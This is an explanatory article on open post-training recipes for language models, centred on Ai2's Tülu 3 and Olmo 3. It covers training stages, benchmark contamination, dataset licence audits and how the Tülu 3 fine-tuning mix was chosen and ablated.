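# Post-training recipes for open language models: choosing data, removing test questions and checking licences

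## What post-training is and what an open recipe contains

To build a language model, developers first feed it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. The result is called a base model. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers, so that it follows instructions, works through problems and refuses harmful requests. In an open recipe, the developers publish the data and the steps so that other people can check, repeat or change the work.

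Two unusually well-documented recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. Tülu 3, released in November 2024, is a post-training recipe that Ai2 applied to Meta's existing base models. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, covers all of training, from pretraining to the finished model.

Slides from a 2026 University of Washington course illustrate what post-training changes. Given the text "Q: What is 2+2? A:", a base model continued with "Four." It then added that the number becomes 0 when you differentiate it, switched to Chinese, asked how fast one would have to move to catch up with light, and began answering with a passage on special relativity. A post-trained model, given only "What is 2+2?", replied that 2 + 2 equals 4 and stopped.

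The base model got the sum right, and the extra questions it added were a plausible continuation, since many web pages list one quiz question after another. It lacked the tendency to treat the text as a request, give one answer and stop. Its prompt also included "Q:" and "A:", which hinted that an answer was due, while the post-trained model answered without them.

### The three stages

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both go through three post-training stages in the same order. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Each training example is a prompt followed by a good answer, written by a person or by another model, called the teacher model. Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B SFT*, the public description page for one of the Tülu 3 models, includes a sample of the format. The user asks how the assistant is doing, and the assistant politely replies that it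 is a computer program without feelings but is working as expected. Markers show where each turn begins and where the text ends. Training makes each token of such a reply a little more likely, including the end marker, which is how the model learns to stop when its answer is complete. For a model meant to reason at length, the example answer also includes a thinking trace, the written reasoning that comes before the final answer.

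Imitation shows the model only good answers, so preference tuning adds worse ones for comparison. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. If the prompt asks for a two-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue, the better answer might be two correct sentences and the worse one five paragraphs. Training shifts the model towards the better answer and away from the worse one. Ai2 used preference data partly to get shorter answers from Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 that replies without a thinking trace. Both recipes use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from the pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older and better-known method, usually trains a separate model to score answers first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy, optimal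 control and recent machine learning.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Each training example contains a prompt and a way to check the result, but no model answer to imitate. For "What is 17 times 24?", the example includes the correct answer, 408. The model writes several attempts, a program compares the final number in each with 408, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. For a programming task, the program runs the code against tests. For an instruction such as "answer in under fifty words", it counts the words. Nobody has to write out the reasoning, which makes the method attractive when checking an answer is easier than producing one.

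For each Tülu 3 model, Ai2 released a copy from the end of every stage, so outsiders can see what each stage did. The smallest model has 8 billion parameters (another word for weights). On GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems, it scored 76.2% after SFT, 84.3% after preference tuning and 87.6% after RLVR. Over the same stages, its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2 to 85.5. A later stage can weaken something that an earlier one added, and outsiders couldn't see this from the finished model's score alone.

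The boundary between base training and post-training is also not sharp. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes midtraining, a stage of base training that comes after pretraining and before a final stage that extends the model to long documents. Midtraining uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text than pretraining, and the team included instructions and thinking traces in it. The base model was still only predicting text, but some of that text looked like post-training data. Not every model needs all three stages of post-training. The team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model to make a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, and used it to study how the base model's data affects what reinforcement learning can achieve.

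### Open weights and full openness

Models described as "open" differ in what is released with them. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) says a model has open weights if anyone can download and run its trained weights, and is open-source if its training data and code are released as well. Ai2 calls a model "fully open" if its data, code and weights are all public, which is a less ambiguous term than "open-source".

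Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. But Alibaba has not published the data used to train it and, according to Ettinger and colleagues, has not released its base model. Olmo 3 Think 32B is a fully open model of the same size, with every dataset and many intermediate versions available. In the Olmo team's own tests, an updated version, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, beat Qwen by 78.1% to 70.9% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but trailed it by 57.5% to 67.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

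Some releases fall in between. Lambert's main example is Nemotron, from the chip maker NVIDIA, which comes with much of its training data but not all of it. Tülu 3 is an open recipe, since Ai2 published the post-training data and code, but the resulting models are not fully open because they are built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 states on the model's page that the size and composition of Llama's training corpus are unknown. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on openness, rates the Tülu 3 code as well documented and the base model as "entirely undocumented".

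### What a full recipe publishes

Someone who wants to repeat a post-training run, or find out why it worked, needs rather more than a dataset and a description. A full recipe contains:

- The prompts, ideally with a record of where each one came from.
- The answers. For SFT these are the texts to imitate, for preference tuning the better and worse answer in each pair, and for RLVR the solutions or tests that a program checks against. It matters which teacher model wrote them.
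- The mixing proportions, meaning how much of each source went in. For its base training, Ai2 released both the "pool" of cleaned text, about 9 trillion tokens, and the "mix" of about 6 trillion that it drew from the pool, in which some material may appear more than once. Two teams with the same pool and different mixes would end up with different models.
- The settings. For SFT on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, Ai2 went through the data twice, in batches of 128 examples, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.000005.
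- The code that prepared the data and ran the training.
- The tests, down to the way each question reaches the model. Ai2's GSM8K scores, for instance, come from prompts that include eight worked examples, and a different number can change the result.
- The checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from during and after training.

The Olmo 3 release includes all of these and the training logs. In its release announcement, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 calls the whole collection the "model flow" and argues that many useful changes to a model have to be made well before the last step, which someone with only the final weights cannot do.

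Training settings are expensive to find. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days, and the team ran each of its stages several times to compare learning rates and other settings. Anyone who starts from the published values can skip much of that search. The estimate leaves out most of the research that led to the recipe, so the full cost was higher.

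### Contamination

Developers compare recipes by their benchmark scores, but a score is only meaningful if the model has not already trained on the questions. The presence of benchmark questions or answers in training data is called contamination. Most benchmarks are public, so their questions can be copied into training data by accident. Suppose a maths benchmark includes this question: a baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 59 rolls, so how many are left? Someone might discuss it on a forum page that ends up in the pretraining text, or a user might paste it into a chatbot to test it, and a log of the conversation might end up in an SFT dataset. Either way, the model trains on both the question and its answer.

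When tested, the model can answer 25 without doing any arithmetic. If the question is changed so that the baker has 8 trays, the model may well get it wrong. The benchmark was supposed to measure whether the model can solve problems of this type, including new ones, but for this question it measured whether the model remembered the answer.

One leaked question hardly changes a score, but questions tend to leak in batches because people copy whole benchmarks. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model can solve 60% of such problems without having seen them. If 20 of the questions leaked and the model memorised them all, it will get those right and about 48 of the other 80, for a score of about 68. A model that solves 65% without leaked questions would then look worse. Someone choosing between the two recipes would pick the wrong one, and might attribute its higher score to a good choice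 of data.

Contamination can also mislead research on training methods. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments in which spurious rewards, which do not depend on whether an answer is correct, improved benchmark results as much as true rewards did. They suggest contaminated midtraining data as a possible explanation. If the model already contains the answers, almost any further training might bring them out, and a researcher could mistake that for learning. They therefore removed overlaps between the RL-Zero training prompts and the pretraining and midtraining text, which they could do because they had that text. The Tülu 3 team could search its own post-training data for test questions, but could not search Llama's training data.

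### Licences and terms of use

Training data is usually someone else's work originally, so anyone who redistributes it as part of a recipe needs permission. A licence is a standing permission that the rights holder gives to everyone, subject to conditions. Most post-training datasets fall into four groups.

Attribution licences allow nearly any use as long as the user credits the source. The common ones are CC BY, from Creative Commons, and ODC-BY, which Open Data Commons wrote for databases. Ai2 moved Dolma, its large pretraining dataset, to ODC-BY after researchers had used the data in ways Ai2 had not expected and asked for more flexible terms. Ai2's *Making a switch* explains that people may copy, redistribute and build on Dolma, and can put their own work under a different licence. Anything they redistribute must carry a notice that it came from Dolma.

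Non-commercial licences, such as CC BY-NC, allow copying and adaptation but not for commercial purposes. A university can train on such data with little worry, but a company that plans to sell access to the resulting model may be unable to use the same dataset or a larger collection that contains it.

Permissive software licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT, let people use, modify, sell and redistribute the material if they keep the licence notice. These licences were written for program code, and it is not always clear how they apply to data such as chat transcripts. In 2025 the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW, a permissive licence meant to cover weights, data and code together.

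Many datasets have no licence. Authors normally keep their copyright unless they give it away, so people who download an unlicensed dataset cannot show that they have permission to use it.

A model's weights have their own licence, which can differ from the data's. The Tülu 3 models remain under Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License because they began as Llama models, even if Ai2's additions are open. Lambert does not count such custom licences as open source because they attach extra conditions. For example, Llama 4's licence requires the phrase "Built with Llama". The licence for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model once they pass $20 million. Courts have tested few of these conditions.

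Terms of use differ from a licence. They are a contract between a company that runs a service and its users, and they matter here because so much post-training data consists of answers from commercial chatbots. The terms often forbid customers to train a competing model on those answers. AI companies seem to take the ban seriously. Interconnects' *Tülu 3*, an article in Lambert's newsletter, gives it as part of the reason closed labs train on their own models' answers instead of GPT-4's.

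It is doubtful that an American court would enforce the ban. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal analysis, argues that the companies probably own no copyright in their models' output. If so, they would have to sue for breach of contract, and federal copyright law can override contract claims that overlap with it, a principle called preemption. The analysis compares their position to that of Genius, a lyrics website that tried to enforce a scraping ban against Google although it did not own the lyrics. According to the analysis, bans on competition are the terms courts are most likely to reject, though the outcome could depend on which federal circuit hears the case.

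A dataset can therefore have a clear licence even when it is unclear how its contents were obtained. Suppose somebody collects ten thousand chatbot answers and publishes them under Apache 2.0. The licence covers only the rights the collector had to give, which may be few, and it does not settle whether the collector broke a contract by gathering the answers. A stranger who downloads the file never agreed to that contract, but a company with its own account with the chatbot's maker did agree to the terms, and its lawyers may want to know where the answers came from.

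## Borrowed training data and the first licence audits, 2022 to 2024

In early 2022 OpenAI described how it had trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained a base model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings for further training. The Tülu 3 team describe early post-training in general as following this recipe of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then preference tuning. OpenAI published the method but not the data. Few universities could pay people to write and rank tens of thousands of answers, so open groups looked for data they could borrow.

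### Where the example answers came from

Meta released its LLaMA base models to researchers in February 2023. The following month, a group at Stanford turned one of the smaller ones into an assistant called Alpaca. They gave an OpenAI model a few hand-written tasks and had it invent and answer more, which produced 52,000 instructions with answers. Most of the answers were short. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an audit of training data, put the average at 270 characters, or two to three sentences.

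Vicuna, which appeared later the same month, was trained on longer and more natural exchanges from ShareGPT, a website where users shared their ChatGPT conversations. Users had written the prompts and ChatGPT the answers, and many conversations ran to several turns. The Vicuna group announced in their title that the model had reached "90%* ChatGPT quality", as judged by GPT-4. They never released their exact dataset, and later projects mostly used a reconstruction uploaded to Hugging Face from an account called anon8231489123.

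The Open Assistant project asked volunteers to write both sides of each conversation and to rank each other's answers. Mahari and colleagues count about 10,000 of its conversations, in 20 languages. The dataset took longer to build than a file of chatbot logs, but its contributors knew what they were contributing to.

The fourth set, used in LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), from Meta and several universities, had only 1,000 examples, which the researchers had picked or written for quality and variety. The answers averaged about 3,000 characters, more than ten times the length of Alpaca's. People liked the resulting model's answers at least as much as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. On that view a thousand excellent examples should be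 enough, and many people in the field came to believe that a small, clean set beats a large, messy one.

The result is real, but it supports a narrower claim than that belief. The people in the comparison said which answer they preferred, and style strongly influences such judgements. Their preferences are much weaker evidence of whether the model can carry a long calculation through to the end. In the first Tülu project (June 2023), by contrast, researchers from Ai2 and the University of Washington trained the same base models on a dozen public datasets, and no single dataset gave the best results on every test. The Tülu 3 team later cited that study for the finding that complex reasoning, coding and precise instruction following all benefit from mixing in additional data.

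### Preference data without people

All of this addressed the first half of the InstructGPT recipe. Open groups had much less data for the second half, because human rankings are slow and expensive to collect. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human annotators with GPT-4.

They gathered 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool ranged from GPT-4 down to Pythia-12B, a weak early open model, and deliberately included several sizes of the same model family. The small and large versions of Llama 2's chat model, for example, write in much the same style, but the large one usually gives better answers. If the pool had included only one size, a model trained on the data might have learned that this style was good or bad in itself. To vary the answers further, the researchers put a randomly chosen principle in front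 of each prompt, such as an instruction to be especially honest.

GPT-4 then read all four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. Scoring them side by side made GPT-4 less likely to judge one answer more strictly than another. Cui and colleagues averaged each answer's four scores and made a preference pair from any two answers with different averages, which produced 340,025 pairs. The largest human-ranked set in their comparison, from Anthropic, had 118,263.

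Cui and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's scores match human preferences. They trained a model on the scores alone and used it to predict which of two answers human annotators had preferred in four existing datasets. It was right 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing and 60.1% for the best earlier open model with results on all four datasets. The scores therefore reflect human preferences, though far from perfectly, and the researchers list GPT-4's fairness as a judge among their assumptions.

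Two models made UltraFeedback popular, and neither project had to pay people to rank answers. Hugging Face trained Zephyr, released in October 2023, from the base model Mistral 7B, using SFT on a dataset called UltraChat and then DPO on UltraFeedback. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), who built UltraChat, state that it "does not involve human queries", so language models wrote both sides of the conversations in Zephyr's SFT data. A month later, Ai2's Tülu 2 showed that DPO on UltraFeedback also worked for a model with 70 billion parameters.

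### Where these models still lagged

Zephyr and Tülu 2 did well on chat tests, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. By late 2024 they were clearly behind on MATH, a set of competition problems; GSM8K, the school maths benchmark; and IFEval, which gives instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The Tülu 3 team measured the gap by training newer Llama base models on the Tülu 2 data. The table compares those scores with those of Meta's own post-trained models.

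| Model | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Tülu 2 data | 14.0 | 60.4 | 42.3 |
| 8B, Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 42.5 | 83.4 | 80.6 |
| 70B, Tülu 2 data | 33.1 | 83.2 | 57.7 |
| 70B, Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 56.4 | 93.7 | 88.0 |

The base models are the same or nearly the same, so most of the difference must come from post-training. The comparison is a little unfair to Tülu 2, because these versions stopped after SFT, while Meta's models were trained further. But Ai2's next SFT mix, also without preference tuning, raised the 8B model's IFEval score from 42.3 to 72.8, which suggests that the SFT data caused much of the gap.

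Tülu 2's SFT mix seems to have had too few examples of the right kind, since general chat contains little competition maths and not many requests with a checkable constraint. Its size doesn't explain the model's lower scores, because it had about 326,000 examples, hundreds of times as many as LIMA. The companies whose models scored better did not share their data. As of 20 November 2024, according to the Tülu 3 team, no model in the top 50 of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data.

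### Why provenance became a problem

Open groups would have to collect more data from more places, and by then it was getting hard to trace where the data came from. Mahari and colleagues use the example of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Its makers took paragraphs from 539 Wikipedia articles and paid crowd workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. Wikipedia's contributors have rights in the paragraphs, and the makers may have rights in the questions. Someone then packages SQuAD with many other datasets, and someone else samples from that collection to make a new one. By the audit's count, the Flan Collection alone contains 450 datasets. Each repackager can attach a new licence, and the original conditions are easily overlooked.

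Some of those conditions also conflict. About a third of the datasets in the audit have a share-alike clause, which requires any adaptation to carry the same licence as the original. A collection that includes two datasets with different share-alike licences can't satisfy both. Mahari and colleagues found that people who assemble collections often replace the original licences with a new one, which is sometimes looser. They cite WizardCoder, a programming model whose makers licensed it for commercial use although they had trained it on OpenAI outputs. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its outputs to train competing models.

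Mahari and colleagues argue that the law could treat a few thousand chat prompts written for fine-tuning differently from the trillions of tokens of copyrighted web text used in pretraining. American developers usually defend pretraining as fair use, an exception to copyright that depends partly on whether the new use has a different purpose from the original. Training a language model on a novel uses it for a new purpose, whereas an SFT dataset is made for training in the first place. By this argument, fair use is a weaker defence for SFT data, so the dataset's licence matters more. This was a legal argument in 2023, not a ruling, and it doesn't carry over directly to the European Union, which has no fair-use rule but does have an exception for data mining.

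### The Data Provenance Initiative's audit

Mahari and colleagues, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, set out to find the real licences for 44 widely used collections of post-training data, containing 1,858 datasets. For each dataset, they tried to record where the original text came from (a website, human writers or a model), who turned it into a dataset, and which collection later included it. Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to find the original text sources, because the collections rarely listed them.

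The licence itself took five steps.

1. The annotator collected every licence that anyone had reported for the dataset, on GitHub, Hugging Face, the research index Papers with Code, arXiv and the collection's own pages.
2. The annotator looked for a licence that the authors had given to the data, as opposed to the code that came with it. A label on Hugging Face counted only if the dataset's creator had uploaded it.
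3. The annotator recorded the type: a standard licence such as MIT or CC BY-SA, a custom one, a form for requesting permission, or "unspecified" if nothing turned up.
4. The team sorted the licences by what they demand of a model developer, namely whether commercial use is allowed, whether the source needs credit, and whether there is a share-alike clause. If a dataset had several licences, the strictest condition counted.
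5. The team added facts that a company's lawyers might want when a licence is unclear, including who made the dataset and how many people already use it.

They also recorded languages, tasks, text lengths and dates, and used GPT-4 to label the topics from a sample of 100 examples. Developers can search the resulting database and download only the datasets that meet their conditions.

The team then compared its findings with the licence information on the hosting and index sites. The last column shows how many datasets a site marked as open to commercial use, and how many of those the team agreed were open.

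| Site | No licence shown | Same category as the audit | Looser than the audit | Commercial labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% | 349 of 519 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% | 176 of 462 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% | 313 of 351 |

After all five steps, the annotators had found no licence for 31% of the datasets. Many of the others had a licence that the site didn't show.

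The "looser" column includes blanks, because the audit scored a site as too permissive if it showed no licence for a dataset limited to non-commercial use. On Hugging Face, such blanks account for 217 of the 505 cases. In another 164, the site displayed a commercial licence but the annotators found no licence for the data. The mistake most likely to get a company into trouble is a commercial label on a dataset whose creators had ruled out commercial use. Hugging Face had 122 of those, or 28% of all the datasets that the audit classed as non-commercial or academic-only. Mahari and colleagues think contributors usually make this mistake innocently, by copying an MIT licence from a GitHub repository to the dataset's page when it covers only the code.

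These numbers also depend on how the audit classifies OpenAI's terms of use, its second most common "licence" at 12.3%. It treats them as a non-commercial licence. If the terms bind only OpenAI's customers, some datasets would move out of the restricted group and the error count would fall.

Non-commercial and academic-only datasets made up 61% of datasets from 2023, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years. Nearly half of these restricted datasets contained machine-generated text, compared with 13% of those that allowed commercial use. The long, varied, chat-style data that open groups most wanted was more likely to be restricted. Audits in 2025 and 2026 traced licences beyond datasets to models and applications.

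### How Tülu 3 checked its sources

For Tülu 3, Ai2 surveyed public post-training datasets and reviewed each one by hand. The team looked for variety and for skills they wanted to improve, and accepted only datasets with "clear and correct" licences. Correctness was the harder standard to meet because licence labels are often wrong. Many public datasets are made of other datasets, so the reviewers also traced the parts, checked the licence of each, and removed any with problems.

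ShareGPT was the most prominent dataset that Ai2 dropped for Tülu 3. Its users had put their conversations on the internet, but they had never agreed to let anyone train models on them or release them as a dataset. Ai2 had included ShareGPT in its first two Tülu mixes. For Tülu 3's SFT mix, the team instead used 100,000 prompts from WildChat, another large set of real conversations with ChatGPT. The WildChat researchers offered free access to the chatbot, and users agreed in return that the researchers could collect and publish what they typed.

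The swap fixes the problem of the users' consent, but it doesn't resolve the issue of OpenAI's terms on using its models' answers, because those models wrote the answers in both datasets.

HelpSteer2 shows why a dataset's sources need checking as well as its licence. The Tülu 3 team left this preference dataset out of their final training data because its prompts drew on ShareGPT. A reviewer who checked only the dataset's own licence would have approved it, since NVIDIA had released it under CC BY 4.0, one of the easiest licences to comply with. In the team's experiments, the 8B model did worse when trained on HelpSteer2 alone than on the mix they eventually chose, so leaving it out probably did little harm to performance.

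Leaving out ShareGPT also kept a source of benchmark questions out of the training data. The team found that the Hugging Face copy overlapped with 19% of the questions in each of two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. WildChat also overlaps with benchmark questions, and Ai2 had to clean it before use.

### UltraFeedback, part by part

UltraFeedback had both kinds of problem, in different parts. Cui and colleagues took its prompts from six public sources. The sizes in the table are approximate, and the figure for FLAN and FalseQA is the total minus the others.

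| Source | Prompts | What it contains | In Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 20,000 | ChatGPT conversations that users posted online | Removed over provenance |
| TruthfulQA | 800 | A benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions | Removed as test material |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | Instructions that a model rewrote to make them harder | Kept |
| UltraChat | 10,000 | Conversations generated entirely by models | Kept |
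| FLAN | 23,000 with FalseQA | A compilation of older language-processing tasks | Kept |
| FalseQA | see FLAN | Questions with a false premise | Kept |

Cui and colleagues deliberately included all of TruthfulQA because they wanted prompts that test truthfulness, and its reference answers made GPT-4's scoring easier. To check for contamination, they searched for runs of 13 tokens shared with three test sets (AlpacaEval and the test portions of Evol-Instruct and UltraChat) and removed 48 prompts. TruthfulQA was not among the three. They disclosed that they had not checked other benchmarks and advised anyone using the data to do so.

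In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, Lambert (username natolambert) pointed out that Zephyr had been trained on UltraFeedback, as had a model that Ai2 was then building. He thought this probably gave the models an unrealistic boost on TruthfulQA, though he had no measurement of its size. Another user asked for a list of the affected models. The thread was later closed for inactivity.

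The Tülu 3 version of the most widely used open preference dataset has 41,635 prompts, 22,332 (about a third) fewer than the original. Nearly all of the missing prompts were removed because of where they came from. ShareGPT and TruthfulQA together account for about 20,800 of them. The other 1,500 or so were probably removed in further checks against benchmarks or in the routine cleaning that Ai2 applied to all its datasets, which deleted empty messages and texts with certain keywords, such as "OpenAI".

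For the final mix, Ai2 kept only the prompts and generated new answers and scores with an updated version of the UltraFeedback method. This also removed the 2023 answers, many of which came from models much weaker than the one Ai2 was training.

### What a licence review can't establish

A licence can grant only the rights held by the person who attached it. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) discuss "license laundering", in which someone who doesn't own a work redistributes it under a licence of their own choosing. A reviewer then sees an ordinary CC BY notice on the page. Tracing a dataset's parts, as Ai2 did, helps only if the licence labels on those parts are accurate. Mahari and colleagues had the same difficulty. They recorded what dataset authors said about their own licences and assumed that those authors had some copyright in what they had made, but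 warned that this needs a case-by-case analysis.

The problem is clear in the 41,635 prompts that survived. The FLAN part is a compilation of other people's datasets, many built on text from still other people. Kandpal and colleagues point out that an open licence on a collection doesn't necessarily extend to the documents inside it. ODC-BY, the licence on Ai2's own pretraining set Dolma, explicitly covers only the collection. WildChat has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its users could give permission for their own words, but that permission doesn't cover a newspaper article that one of them pasted in for a summary.

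Models wrote the roughly 20,000 prompts from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, close to half of what was left. Evol-Instruct began with instructions from Alpaca, another borrowed dataset, and those instructions came from an OpenAI model. Kandpal and colleagues consider it unsettled whether people can choose the licence for a model's output if that model was trained on unlicensed material. A reviewer can therefore establish which model wrote a prompt and which licence its publisher chose, and still not know whether the licence is valid.

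Kandpal and colleagues applied a stricter standard to their own dataset, 8 terabytes of openly licensed text for pretraining. They accepted only sources where they were confident that the actual rights holder had supplied the licence, which ruled out several popular collections, and they avoided model-generated text altogether. For the small part of their data made up of task datasets, they relied on the Data Provenance Initiative's records. Very little of Tülu 3's training data would meet this standard, because so many of its prompts and answers come from models. A post-training team in 2024 that wanted competitive results could hardly have adopted it.

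Kandpal and colleagues say that wrongly licensed material may have got through even this stricter standard, and that a government report in the public domain can quote a book still in copyright. They gathered their data in late 2024, and some owners may have changed their licences since.

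## How Tülu 3 chose its fine-tuning data, November 2024

After the licence review, Ai2 had plenty of public data, but not enough of the kinds it needed most. The Tülu 3 team started from the skills they wanted the model to have: knowledge recall, reasoning, maths, coding, precise instruction following, general chat and safety. They chose benchmarks for these skills and concentrated on the ones where Llama models trained on the Tülu 2 data had fallen behind.

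### From a list of skills to a dataset

For most skills, the team could start with public datasets. For variety, they took real conversations from WildChat, volunteer-written ones from Open Assistant, the FLAN compilation, and No Robots, a set of 9,500 prompts with answers by expert workers. Other datasets each served one skill. OpenMathInstruct 2 and NuminaMath contain maths problems with solutions, Evol-CodeAlpaca contains programming tasks, SciRIFF covers scientific papers, TableGPT covers tables, and Aya has prompts in many languages. The team rejected some other maths datasets because they brought no benefit in early trials or had restrictive licences. Where public data fell short, the team used language models to write new prompts.

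Ai2 put 939,344 of the 23.3 million candidate prompts into the SFT mix, or about 1 in 25. The share is this low because one dataset, OpenMathInstruct 2, has 22 million problems, and Ai2 used only 50,000 of them. About two thirds of the other 1.36 million candidates went into the mix, and the team saved some of the rest for preference tuning.

| Skill | Main sources | Prompts in the SFT mix | Share |
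|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Newly generated problems, NuminaMath, OpenMathInstruct 2 | 334,252 | 36% |
| Coding | Evol-CodeAlpaca, newly generated Python questions | 142,275 | 15% |
| General chat | WildChat, No Robots, Open Assistant | 116,872 | 12% |
| Safety and refusals | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot | 110,983 | 12% |
| Knowledge recall | FLAN, SciRIFF, TableGPT | 104,982 | 11% |
| Many languages | Aya | 100,000 | 11% |
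| Precise instruction following | Newly generated instructions | 29,980 | 3% |

Ai2 puts the split at 57% from public sources and 43% generated in-house.

The team chose these proportions by experiment, not by formula. They first built a separate mix for each skill. For maths, they tried different combinations of maths data and kept the one that gave the best maths scores, ignoring every other test. The resulting model might be useless for chat, but its maths score was a rough upper limit on what a general model could reach with the data they had.

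The Tülu 3 team then combined the best single-skill mixes into a first general mix and compared its scores with those the single-skill mixes had reached. When a skill lagged, they added or removed datasets and trained again. They also cut very large datasets so that these wouldn't dominate the mix. For example, they reduced WildChat from 241,307 prompts to 100,000 and Aya from 202,285 to 100,000. The first three intermediate versions improved as the team added new datasets. The next two scored slightly lower after the team removed prompts that overlapped with benchmark questions.

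This kind of trial and error is affordable with a small model. One SFT run for the 8B model took six hours on 32 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours, which would cost under $400 at the Olmo 3 cost estimate's rate of $2 per GPU-hour. A run for the 70B model took 50 hours on 64 GPUs and would cost about $6,400 at the same rate.

### Prompts from personas

A language model asked to write a hundred thousand maths problems soon starts repeating itself, a failure known as mode collapse. To avoid this, Ai2 followed earlier research and included a different persona (a description of a person) in each request. It used about 250,000 personas from a collection named Persona Hub.

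The prompt for a hard maths problem begins "Create a math problem related to the following persona", followed by a description such as "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks". Notes at the end specify that the problem should be one only top talents could solve, make full use of the description and have no more than two sub-problems. The model should also leave out the solution. For the researcher, the model might write a problem about how quickly an error shrinks over repeated training steps, and for a beekeeper, one about the geometry of a honeycomb.

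Ai2 had GPT-4o write about 220,000 maths problems, from school arithmetic to advanced work, and solve each one step by step in a separate request. It made 35,000 Python questions in a similar way, but had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the programs that answer them.

GPT-4o needed more guidance to write instructions with a checkable constraint. The team wrote 33 examples by hand, one or two for each of the 25 types of constraint in the IFEval benchmark. They then gave GPT-4o a persona, one of the examples and a constraint, and asked it to write a new instruction. For a chef, this might be a request for a soup recipe in exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4o also wrote the answers, for a total of 29,980 training examples.

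Prompts from existing datasets usually came with answers, and the team kept those written by a person or a frontier model such as GPT-4o. If a large dataset contained answers from several models, they used only those from the best, which for WildChat meant GPT-4. GPT-4o wrote new answers if there were none or if a weaker model had written them, as in the safety dataset WildGuardMix. The team deleted answers that contained information about models or their developers, which might have taught Tülu to introduce itself as ChatGPT. They also wrote answers to 24 fixed prompts by hand and included each ten times.

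The rule is easy to apply because it depends only on who wrote an answer. It will therefore keep a careless answer from GPT-4o and replace a good one from a smaller model.

### What each part contributed

The 8B model trained on the finished mix averaged 60.1 on the 12 tests the team used during development, up from 48.3 with the Tülu 2 data. The 70B model rose from 63.6 to 72.6. The lead over other open mixes was less clear. RLHFlow SFT V2, another 8B Llama model trained on open data, averaged 56.0, but it beat Tülu 3 on both GSM8K (81.6 to 76.2) and MATH (35.7 to 31.5). Without the safety score, both models average about 57.

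To see how parts of the mix affected the model, the team ran ablations, experiments that remove one part and retrain the model. AlpacaEval, in the last column, is a chat test in which a language model judges the answers.

| 8B model | Average | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 60.1 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 12.4 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 7.5 |
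| Without persona data | 58.6 | 53.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 13.5 |
| Without maths data | 58.2 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 12.0 |

Removing the safety data lowered the safety score and left most of the others roughly where they were.

WildChat helped mainly with chat and slightly with most other skills. The maths data raised GSM8K scores by 12 points and MATH scores by 8, but made up more than a third of the mix.

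Removing the persona data lowered IFEval by 19 points, which accounts for the entire drop in the average, since the other 11 scores rose very slightly in total. The likely cause is the loss of the 29,980 instructions with constraints, which made up only 3% of the mix. The far larger set of persona maths problems seems to have had little effect. The Tülu 3 team write that GSM8K also dropped, but in their results it rose from 76.2 to 76.8. MATH fell by only 1.4 points. The mix still contained about 114,000 other maths problems, so the persona problems may have been redundant.

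The IFEval gain also warrants some caution, because Ai2 generated the training instructions from the benchmark's own list of 25 constraint types. A model can learn those types very well and still fail on others.

Differences of one or two points matter only if they are larger than the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the order of the examples. Across five seeds, the 8B model's average score ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. The ablation effects are several times larger than this 0.3-point range, so they are probably real, though slightly overstated because the score for the full mix comes from the best of the five runs.

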